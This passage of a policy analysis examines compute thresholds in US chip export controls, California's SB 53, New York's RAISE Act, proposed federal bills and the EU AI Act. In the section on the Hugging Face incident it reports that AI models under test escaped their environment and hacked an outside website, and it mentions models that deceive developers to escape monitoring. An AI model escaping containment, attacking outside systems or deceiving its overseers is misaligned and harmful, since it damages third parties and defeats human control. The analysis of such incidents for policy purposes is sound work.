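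GAO also examined how the administration chose each new limit. In August 2000, the industry expected a computer with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available early the next year. The administration set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. Its report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to that speed, and didn't assess how any of them would affect national security. The administration was therefore raising the limit to match what manufacturers were about to sell, without checking whether it still corresponded to a danger. When the limit rose from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for more thorough analysis.

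### A new formula in 2006

The replacement came more than five years after GAO's finding. The Defense and Energy Departments tested alternatives in 2004. In April 2005, the United States proposed one of them to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, and the members agreed to it that December. President Bush reported to Congress in February 2006, and the rule took effect that April.

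The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, explained the change in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula treated cheap, mass-produced processors as equivalent to vector processors, specialised chips that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Vector processors mattered more for weapons research. The formula also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had begun to perform in large quantities for video and sound. Counting these operations overstated the processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

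The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It is the sum of the processors' speeds in trillions of operations per second, with each speed first multiplied by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other. At the new limit of 0.75, a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other computer above 2.5 trillion. The bureau expected licence applications for such computers to fall by about 90%, which meant only six fewer applications over six months.

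This formula classified individual machines better but did not control clusters. The bureau noted that Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already among the world's 500 fastest systems, and it took this into account when setting the limit. In effect, officials had narrowed the rule to the specialised machines they could still deny to other countries.

The 2006 formula was a good correction at first, but it later went out of date. It counts only 64-bit operations, which made sense when the concern was weapons simulations. AI training relies mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and AI chips get much of their speed from processing them, so the formula misses most of what makes these chips useful.

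### AI chips built to fit the limit

The bureau introduced separate controls for AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600. The transfer-rate condition was a sensible response to clustering, because training a large model requires many chips that exchange data quickly.

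Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a similar version of its next chip, the H100. Nvidia could export both without a licence. The slower links hindered training less than regulators had assumed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips.

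In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule. The bureau dropped the data-transfer condition and relied on two measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The density test addresses a simple way round the first limit, which is to divide a powerful chip into smaller ones. If a chip is divided into four, each has a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so the density stays the same.

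For example, Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the TPP limit. Dividing this by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 19.4, also more than three times the density limit. Using 8-bit operations gives the same TPP, because the chip performs twice as many of them per second and each counts for half as much.

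Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a lower band in the 2023 rule, for which exporters had to notify the government. The band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 fell just short of both conditions. The H20 had far less processing power than the H100 but could read its memory faster, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering questions. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or data-transfer speed.

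Each redesign exploited something that the rule then in force did not measure or measured only loosely. The A800 gave up data-transfer speed, which the 2022 rule counted, and kept its full processing speed. The H20 gave up processing speed and gained memory speed, which the 2023 rule did not count. The redesigned chips were still less capable in some respects, so the rules did reduce what China could buy. But a manufacturer can choose which abilities to reduce and will keep the ones its customers value most.

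### The position in late 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. In January a rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) kept the licence requirement for the H200 but replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The change applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and Introl puts the MI325X's TPP at 20,800. As in August 2000, officials seem to have started from particular products and set the limit slightly above them.

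Chinese companies could also rent the chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. Sites networked to work as a single system count together. The requirement can also apply if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

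Counting the combined power of many chips addresses a gap in the computer rules of 2000. A threshold of 12 million in total processing performance corresponds to about 758 H200 chips. At 16-bit precision and full rated speed, these would perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, reaching 10^25 training operations in five months and 10^26 in a little over four years. A company could presumably also rent from several unlinked data centres, each below the threshold.

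This limit will weaken as training methods improve. Even if the compute needed for an ability falls only threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A cluster just below the threshold could then complete the training in under six months. The bureau is accepting comments until January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main points of dispute.

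### A limit designed to move by itself

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control models as well as chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 executive order. Weights are a model's learned parameters, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. The rule covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download.

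The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model. When the bureau issued the rule, the largest open-weight model from a major American developer, Meta's Llama 3.1, had used about 4 × 10^25 operations, so the rule's limit stayed at 10^26. If someone had then released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have risen to that level without any action by officials. The bureau reasoned that requiring a licence for a closed model protects little if a rival can download an open one that is as good.

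The Trump administration dropped the rule before the limit could change. After protests from industry and allied governments, it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

GAO's report of 2000 had already described two proposals for self-adjusting limits on computers. Under the first, from Sandia National Laboratories, the Commerce Department would determine every six months which American processors had entered mass production, and would set the limit at a multiple of one processor's performance. The second would require a licence for any computer fast enough to make the public list of the world's 500 fastest, or perhaps only the top 250 or 100. Supporters liked the list because it used a public benchmark and one or two new chips would not suddenly change the limit.

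Limits of this kind work well for removing controls that no longer achieve anything. Either proposal might have spared Apple its four months, since neither would have needed a new presidential report each time processors improved. They also leave officials less room to choose a number that suits a particular company. But an American official objected that the sales-based version did not rest on national security interests. That objection applies more widely, because sales figures and published models show what people can already obtain, not how dangerous it is. If an open-weight model can help someone design a pathogen, its release is a reason to stop licensing equally capable closed models, even though the danger has grown.

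The rule on weights had a further weakness because it used training compute as a proxy for ability. If a developer had released an open model trained inefficiently with 3 × 10^26 operations, a much better closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have escaped control, although nobody could download anything equivalent. Conversely, an efficient open model trained with 10^25 operations might have matched closed models above 10^26 without raising the limit. The rule would also not have covered the weights of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which by Kaplan's account were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

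A self-adjusting limit could compare models' abilities instead of their training compute, but officials would then need a trusted test of both open and closed models. They would also need a way to lower the limit. The 2025 rule could raise it above 10^26 operations automatically but could not lower it when better methods made smaller training runs dangerous.

### How well delegated updating worked

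Congress let the executive branch change these limits without a new statute, which made simple changes quick. Between July 1999 and January 2002, two presidents raised the tier 3 limit five times, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The 7,000 limit had lasted three and a half years and the 85,000 limit lasted one year, but the three limits between them each lasted seven months or less. The notification level changed more slowly because Congress had added a waiting period. The G4 is an example of the problems this delay caused.

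Replacing the measure took much longer than raising the limit. Experts had been suggesting alternatives to MTOPS since 1999, but the formula stayed in use for computers until 2006, about 15 years after its introduction. In the meantime, raising the limit made the rule look up to date. The January 2001 limit of 85,000 MTOPS was higher than the 70,000 that clusters had reached. This removed the embarrassment of a limit below what clusters could do, but it didn't make clusters any easier to control.

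The AI chip rules suggest that officials can replace a measure faster than they did in 2006. The bureau dropped the data-transfer condition about a year after introducing it. This time it did not wait for dozens of states to agree, and it could see from products on sale exactly how the rule had failed. It can also put export rules into effect before inviting public comment, because American law exempts military and foreign affairs from the usual procedure. Few domestic regulators of AI developers would be able to do the same.

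Speed also made the rules easier to reverse. The administration abandoned the rule on model weights within four months, and the president announced the new policy on the H200 before the bureau wrote it into a rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council produced the November 2026 rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards. This arrangement delegates authority to political officials more than to a technical body. They can change a limit quickly, but the change may reflect trade policy as much as new evidence about the technology.

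Officials also overlooked numbers outside the main limit. One clause exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress about certain exports to countries that supported terrorism. The exemption no longer covered anything after 1998, when the controls began at 2,000 MTOPS. The bureau did not remove it until 2006, and admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure. Another limit for those countries was still 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s, and the bureau kept that limit after converting it to the new formula.

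## The American line at 10^26 operations

The threshold of 10^26 operations in the rescinded rule on model weights came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. California, New York and Illinois have since put the same number into statutes, and members of Congress have put it into a draft federal law. The order used the number only as an interim figure, until the Commerce Department chose its own.

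### An interim figure

The order required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The commerce secretary was to define which models the duty covered and to update the definition regularly. Until the first definition was issued, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

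No known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, but technology soon passed the biological threshold. In June 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times that threshold.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports and keep the threshold at 10^26 operations. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order had let officials change the threshold without new legislation, but the next president could also abolish the threshold just by revoking the order.

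### How the number spread

By then the number had appeared in a California bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power, as well as on developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. One of his objections was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

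A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the compute threshold and dropped the cost condition. Under the law, a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is also a "large frontier developer" and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about certain incidents.

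| Measure | Training operations | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Training cost over $100 million, or $5 million if distilled |
| SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the strictest duties |
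| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that New York's March 2026 amendments adopted California's wording, dropping the cost condition and the coverage of distilled models. The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, uses the same definition.

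Removing the cost condition probably made New York's law more durable. On Heim and Koessler's figures for 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the number of operations a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, $100 million will buy about 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026 and 1.1 × 10^27 in 2030. With the cost condition in place, the effective threshold would have risen eightfold in six years without any vote, while better methods were reducing the compute needed for a dangerous ability.

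Removing the distillation clause had the opposite effect. The clause covered a small model if its developer trained it on the outputs of a model above the threshold and spent more than $5 million on computing, enough for about 7 × 10^24 operations in 2024. Under the wording the three states now share, a distilled model seems to count only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. New York removed the only provision in these laws that dealt directly with distillation, a known way for capable models to fall below the threshold.

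A shared definition lets developers check one number for all three states. But it also means that the three laws go out of date together, and a legislature that updates its own number ends the uniformity. The Center for Data Innovation expects the definitions to diverge over time. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

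### Which models crossed the line

The first model estimated to have passed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, almost 16 months after the executive order. The Center for Data Innovation worries mainly that as more models pass the threshold, developers of harmless ones will have to pay for audits and risk plans.

Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations points to the opposite problem. The company said many had used "considerably less", according to backslashN. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the count includes post-training. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later modifications, so Anthropic's figures can be compared directly with the statute's threshold.

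Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, since one model above the line is enough and its revenue is far above $500 million. The disclosure says only that most of the models were below the line. Another forum user, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models, and perhaps Claude Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic must still publish a risk plan. But the duty to publish a report on each new release applies only to frontier models, so Anthropic could release a model that advances the state of the art without publishing a report on it. Anthropic has long published detailed reports on its main models, but SB 53 would let it stop doing so for those below the line.

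SB 53 does not apply to a developer that keeps every model below 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The revenue test only determines how strictly the law applies to developers above that line. Such a developer would have no duties under the law even if it earned $5 billion a year from a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations that could help an amateur plan a cyberattack on a power grid. The law would apply, though less strictly, to a company with no revenue that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model.

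The disclosure also showed that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had been too high. An official relying on them would have believed that the law covered more Claude models than it did. Officials learned of the error only because Anthropic chose to publish the information, in an article about a different measure, pretraining loss.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, a different part of SB 53 failed to cover an incident that many people expected it to. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of two advanced models in late July with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026)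 reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold".

The statute's list of "critical safety incidents" is a more likely obstacle here than the compute line. Loss of control over a frontier model is on the list only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another entry covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the law defines such risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at a website that hurts nobody fits none of these entries well.

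SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. Wiener told Pho that signing the narrower law had been a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

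Newsom commissioned a report from the state's Government Operations Agency, which published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The report recommends wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, and authority to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. It also recommends mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent checks throughout development.

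Wider incident reporting would close the gap that the Hugging Face case revealed, and the legislature could enact it without changing the 10^26 threshold. The standards for all AI companies are a larger change. Taken literally, they would apply without any compute threshold, so capable models could no longer escape them by falling below one. But California has many AI companies, most of which could never cause a catastrophe, and independent checks on all of them would be expensive. The legislature would probably still need a trigger for the more demanding duties. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

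### Three designs for updating the definition

California's lawmakers considered three arrangements for keeping the threshold current, and enacted the weakest. SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* records that the regulations also needed the approval of a new board. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, so that the law would keep pace with technology, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has the Department of Technology study the definitions each year and recommend changes to the legislature.

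| Design | Who acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | Must issue new regulations every year |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney general | May change the definition by regulation |
| SB 53, as enacted | Department of Technology | Must recommend changes, which need a new statute |

SB 1047 required the agency to act every year, which makes it look like the strongest of the three, but the agency could only have raised the effective threshold, not lowered it. The agency could choose a new number of operations, but the bill fixed the cost condition at $100 million and adjusted it only for inflation. At the prices estimated above, a training run in 2026 would need about 2.9 × 10^26 operations to cost that much. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would therefore have brought in no ordinary model, because training runs below 2.9 ×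 10^26 operations would still have cost too little. The evidence from Anthropic suggests that a regulator would now want to lower the effective threshold.

The July draft avoided this trap by giving the attorney general control of the definition that decided which companies had duties. But it left much to the officeholder's judgment. An attorney general is a lawyer and an elected politician, with no particular expertise in how developers train models. Using the power was also optional, so an attorney general with other priorities could have left the number unchanged for years.

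The first recommendations under the enacted law are due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour training compute over measures such as test scores, which may partly explain why the number has lasted. Even if the department recommends a lower threshold at once, an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. At the published rates of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given ability could fall by a factor of three to ten during that year.

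The legislature has good reasons to keep this power. Lowering the threshold places new costs on companies, and elected members answer to voters for that decision in a way that a department does not. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California still has to make. SB 53's duties are also light. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If the duties consist mostly of publishing plans and reports, an outdated threshold does limited harm to the companies it wrongly includes. It does more harm by missing models below the line, because the state then learns less from the law than it was meant to.

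### What courts allow agencies to do

American courts leave an agency without explicit power to update a threshold little room to do so by reinterpreting the statute, especially when the statute contains a number.

The closest precedent comes from the Clean Air Act, which required a permit for certain new industrial sites that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. These thresholds suited soot and sulphur, but far more sites exceeded them when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to regulate greenhouse gases. The agency estimated that applications for one type of permit would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. It called this result absurd and set a threshold of 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases instead. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not rewrite the statute's numbers, even if they suited greenhouse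 gases poorly.

Two later decisions tightened the limits. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. But the court also recognised in *Loper Bright* that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons.

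If a federal law set the threshold at 10^26 operations, with no provision for changing it, that number would stay in force until Congress amended it. If the law instead covered models above 10^26 operations "or another amount that the secretary sets by regulation", the agency would have a fairly secure power to change the number, particularly if Congress also stated what the secretary must consider. This choice of wording matters more than any later argument by the agency about what Congress intended.

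These decisions bind federal agencies, but state courts follow their own rules. California's Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Under that decision, courts defer strongly to regulations that an agency adopts under a power to make law, and less to an agency's view of what a statute means. The Department of Technology has no lawmaking power over SB 53's definitions.

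How to count operations is still partly open to interpretation. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, or run several trial versions and discard all but one. It isn't obvious which of these operations count toward the final model's total, and the answer could determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. Without an explicit delegation, a court would make the final decision on that technical question too.

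### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft defines models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the states' figure. Independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

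David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the number the day after publication. He wrote that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that leading models use about 10^27 operations, so the proposed line is a hundred times too low, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He also argued that the fixed costs of compliance would weigh most on small developers and give an advantage to rich laboratories, Anthropic among them, which could pay those costs more easily.

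Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies it had been recommending since June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the risks of biological attacks and of losing control over AI as reasons for federal legislation. Neither statement explains the choice of 10^25 operations, but the compute disclosure a few days after Sacks's second intervention provides an argument for it. If models that advanced the state of the art used less than 10^26 operations, and often considerably less, a line at 10^26 misses them, while a line at 10^25 catches any that used at least a tenth of that amount. Sacks's comparison with 10^27 may describe the largest training runs, but not most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026.

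Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. If prices keep falling at the usual rate, renting chips for 10^25 operations would cost about $3.5 million in late 2026, which a start-up with ordinary venture funding can afford. Such a company might then have to pay for periodic evaluations, which cost more than publishing the documents that SB 53 requires. If the number of models grows as forecast, well over a hundred could exceed the line by 2028.

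Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "frontier". Sacks uses the word for the few companies with the most capable models at a given time, and on that view the line should rise as the leaders spend more. If the line is meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability, it should fall as methods improve. If efficiency improves three- to tenfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 would match one that needed 10^26 a year or two earlier. A start-up's model could then be far behind the leaders and still have abilities that the 2023 order was meant to bring to officials' attention. Congress would have to decide which kind of model the line should cover before it could choose an appropriate number.

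Exempting small companies would answer much of Sacks's objection, but the rule would then miss a small company with a dangerous model. Another option is to use 10^25 operations only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended, so that a start-up above the line would at first have to send the government only a short notice.

The draft has another weakness, whichever number it uses. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, leaving only Congress able to adopt stronger rules on the subjects they cover. Hashim compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which sets standards for evaluators and was introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori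 Trahan. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Revenue as a trigger

SB 53 uses revenue to decide which frontier developers face its strictest duties. Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors, and better training methods do not change how it is counted. It also roughly indicates who can afford to comply. The $500 million threshold came partly from political bargaining. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists a higher revenue threshold and the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030, among the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' objections.

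A revenue test can miss developers that train large models but sell little. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company in that position could train a model well above 10^26 operations and still avoid the duties reserved for large developers. So could a laboratory that gives its models away. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rose sharply in February would not face the strictest duties until the following January. AI companies can grow and release several models in that time.

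The legislature knew about part of this gap. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. That is a reasonable way to start a law, but the annual review would have to identify such a company before it caused harm, and a company below the line has no duty to tell the state what its models can do.

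A sum of money fixed in law also loses value as prices rise. Since 1982, American securities rules have allowed individuals with an income of $200,000 or a net worth of $1 million to buy certain private investments, and neither figure has been adjusted for inflation. Regulators meant to pick out a small group of wealthy investors, but inflation and economic growth have enlarged that group. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2023 that the share of households that qualified had grown from under 2% in 1983 to more than 18% in 2022.

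Indexing prevents most of this. In 1976 Congress required companies to notify the government of mergers worth more than $15 million. It did not change the figure until 2000, when it raised it to $50 million and required yearly adjustments from 2005 for changes in the size of the economy. By 2025 the figure had reached $126.4 million without further legislation. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, but SB 53 does not adjust its revenue test.

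The omission is a minor fault in SB 53. At 3% inflation, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $370 million in today's money. The law would then cover somewhat smaller companies than its drafters intended, but only those that had also trained a model above 10^26 operations. The compute line can go out of date much faster, within a year or two instead of decades, and the law would then leave out capable models.

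### Regulating developers instead of models

In June 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a larger change in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They suggested regulating companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year, instead of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Their main argument was that many dangers arise from how a company works. For example, it may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or fail to protect research secrets that would let a rival build the same thing. Banking regulators supervise whole banks for similar reasons, instead of deciding loan by loan what to supervise.

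This approach would have handled Anthropic's disclosure well. It would cover a company that spends billions on research, whether its latest model took 10^25 or 10^27 operations and whether the improvement came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better data. The company would also have little reason to design its training runs around a compute threshold. Unlike a revenue test, a spending test can cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, though not one that spends less than $1 billion a year.

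The approach works less well for small companies with capable models. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. Its total spending on research and chips was certainly much higher, but outsiders could not say by how much, so a regulator would have had trouble deciding whether a $1 billion test covered it. A group that distils a leading model, or fine-tunes one it has downloaded, may need only a few million dollars in total, which would be far below any plausible threshold. A company's size is a reasonable guide to whether it will be among the first to reach a new ability, but a poor guide to whether it will have that ability two years later, when methods are better and chips are cheaper.

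Bank regulation shows what can happen below such a line. In 2018 Congress raised the asset level for the strictest federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 under the lighter rules. Its size was a fair sign of how much damage its failure could do, but a poor sign of how well it was managing its risks.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists six indicators of a company's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, annual AI research spending above $500 million, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also lists training with more than 10^26 operations, a number that a commission could change by regulation. Using several indicators makes it harder for a large company to escape by scoring low on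 one, as a laboratory without revenue can under SB 53. The act also requires a company to develop or control systems with frontier capabilities. This requirement appears to apply in addition to the size test, so the act would exempt large companies with harmless models but would still not cover a small company with a dangerous one.

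## The European line at 10^25 operations and the power to change it

The California ballot measure would let a commission change its compute threshold by regulation. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a similar arrangement. It requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when technology makes a change necessary. The threshold appears to be unchanged more than two years after the Act came into force.

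### Who counts as most advanced

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market has basic duties, such as publishing a summary of the model's training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, officials have been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

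Under the Act, systemic risk depends on high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it expects this level to rise over time. European lawmakers therefore defined the frontier as Sacks prefers in the American dispute, as the leading models at a given moment. Under this definition, a model that can help plan a cyberattack no longer has high-impact capabilities once enough better models exist, even if the attack's targets are no better defended.

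Article 51 provides two routes into the stricter regime. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria for designation, which include the model's parameters, training data and compute, the kinds of material it handles, its benchmark results and its number of users.

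Designation can cover a capable model below the compute line, which California's SB 53 cannot do. But the provider of such a model generally has no duty to notify the Commission, so officials must find the model themselves or hear about it from someone else. The think tank CERRE, in *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), regards reliance on single-number thresholds as a significant departure from the Act's original approach.

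### The 10^23 indication and the counting rules

The basic duties apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines in terms that a company cannot easily check, such as "significant generality". Under the July 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. These criteria are only an indication, so a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 does.

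The Commission took the figure of one billion parameters from the Act's recital 98 and estimated how much compute models of about that size typically need. Its eight examples have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The largest of the eight used the least compute, so parameter count is only a loose guide to compute.

The draft guidelines had put the number at 10^22, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. The Commission raised it to 10^23 because academic groups and non-profits had trained the smallest models in its original sample, purely for research. The change took under three months, from the start of the consultation on 22 April 2025 to the final text on 18 July. The Commission could move this quickly because the guidelines are not binding. They state how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court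 of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

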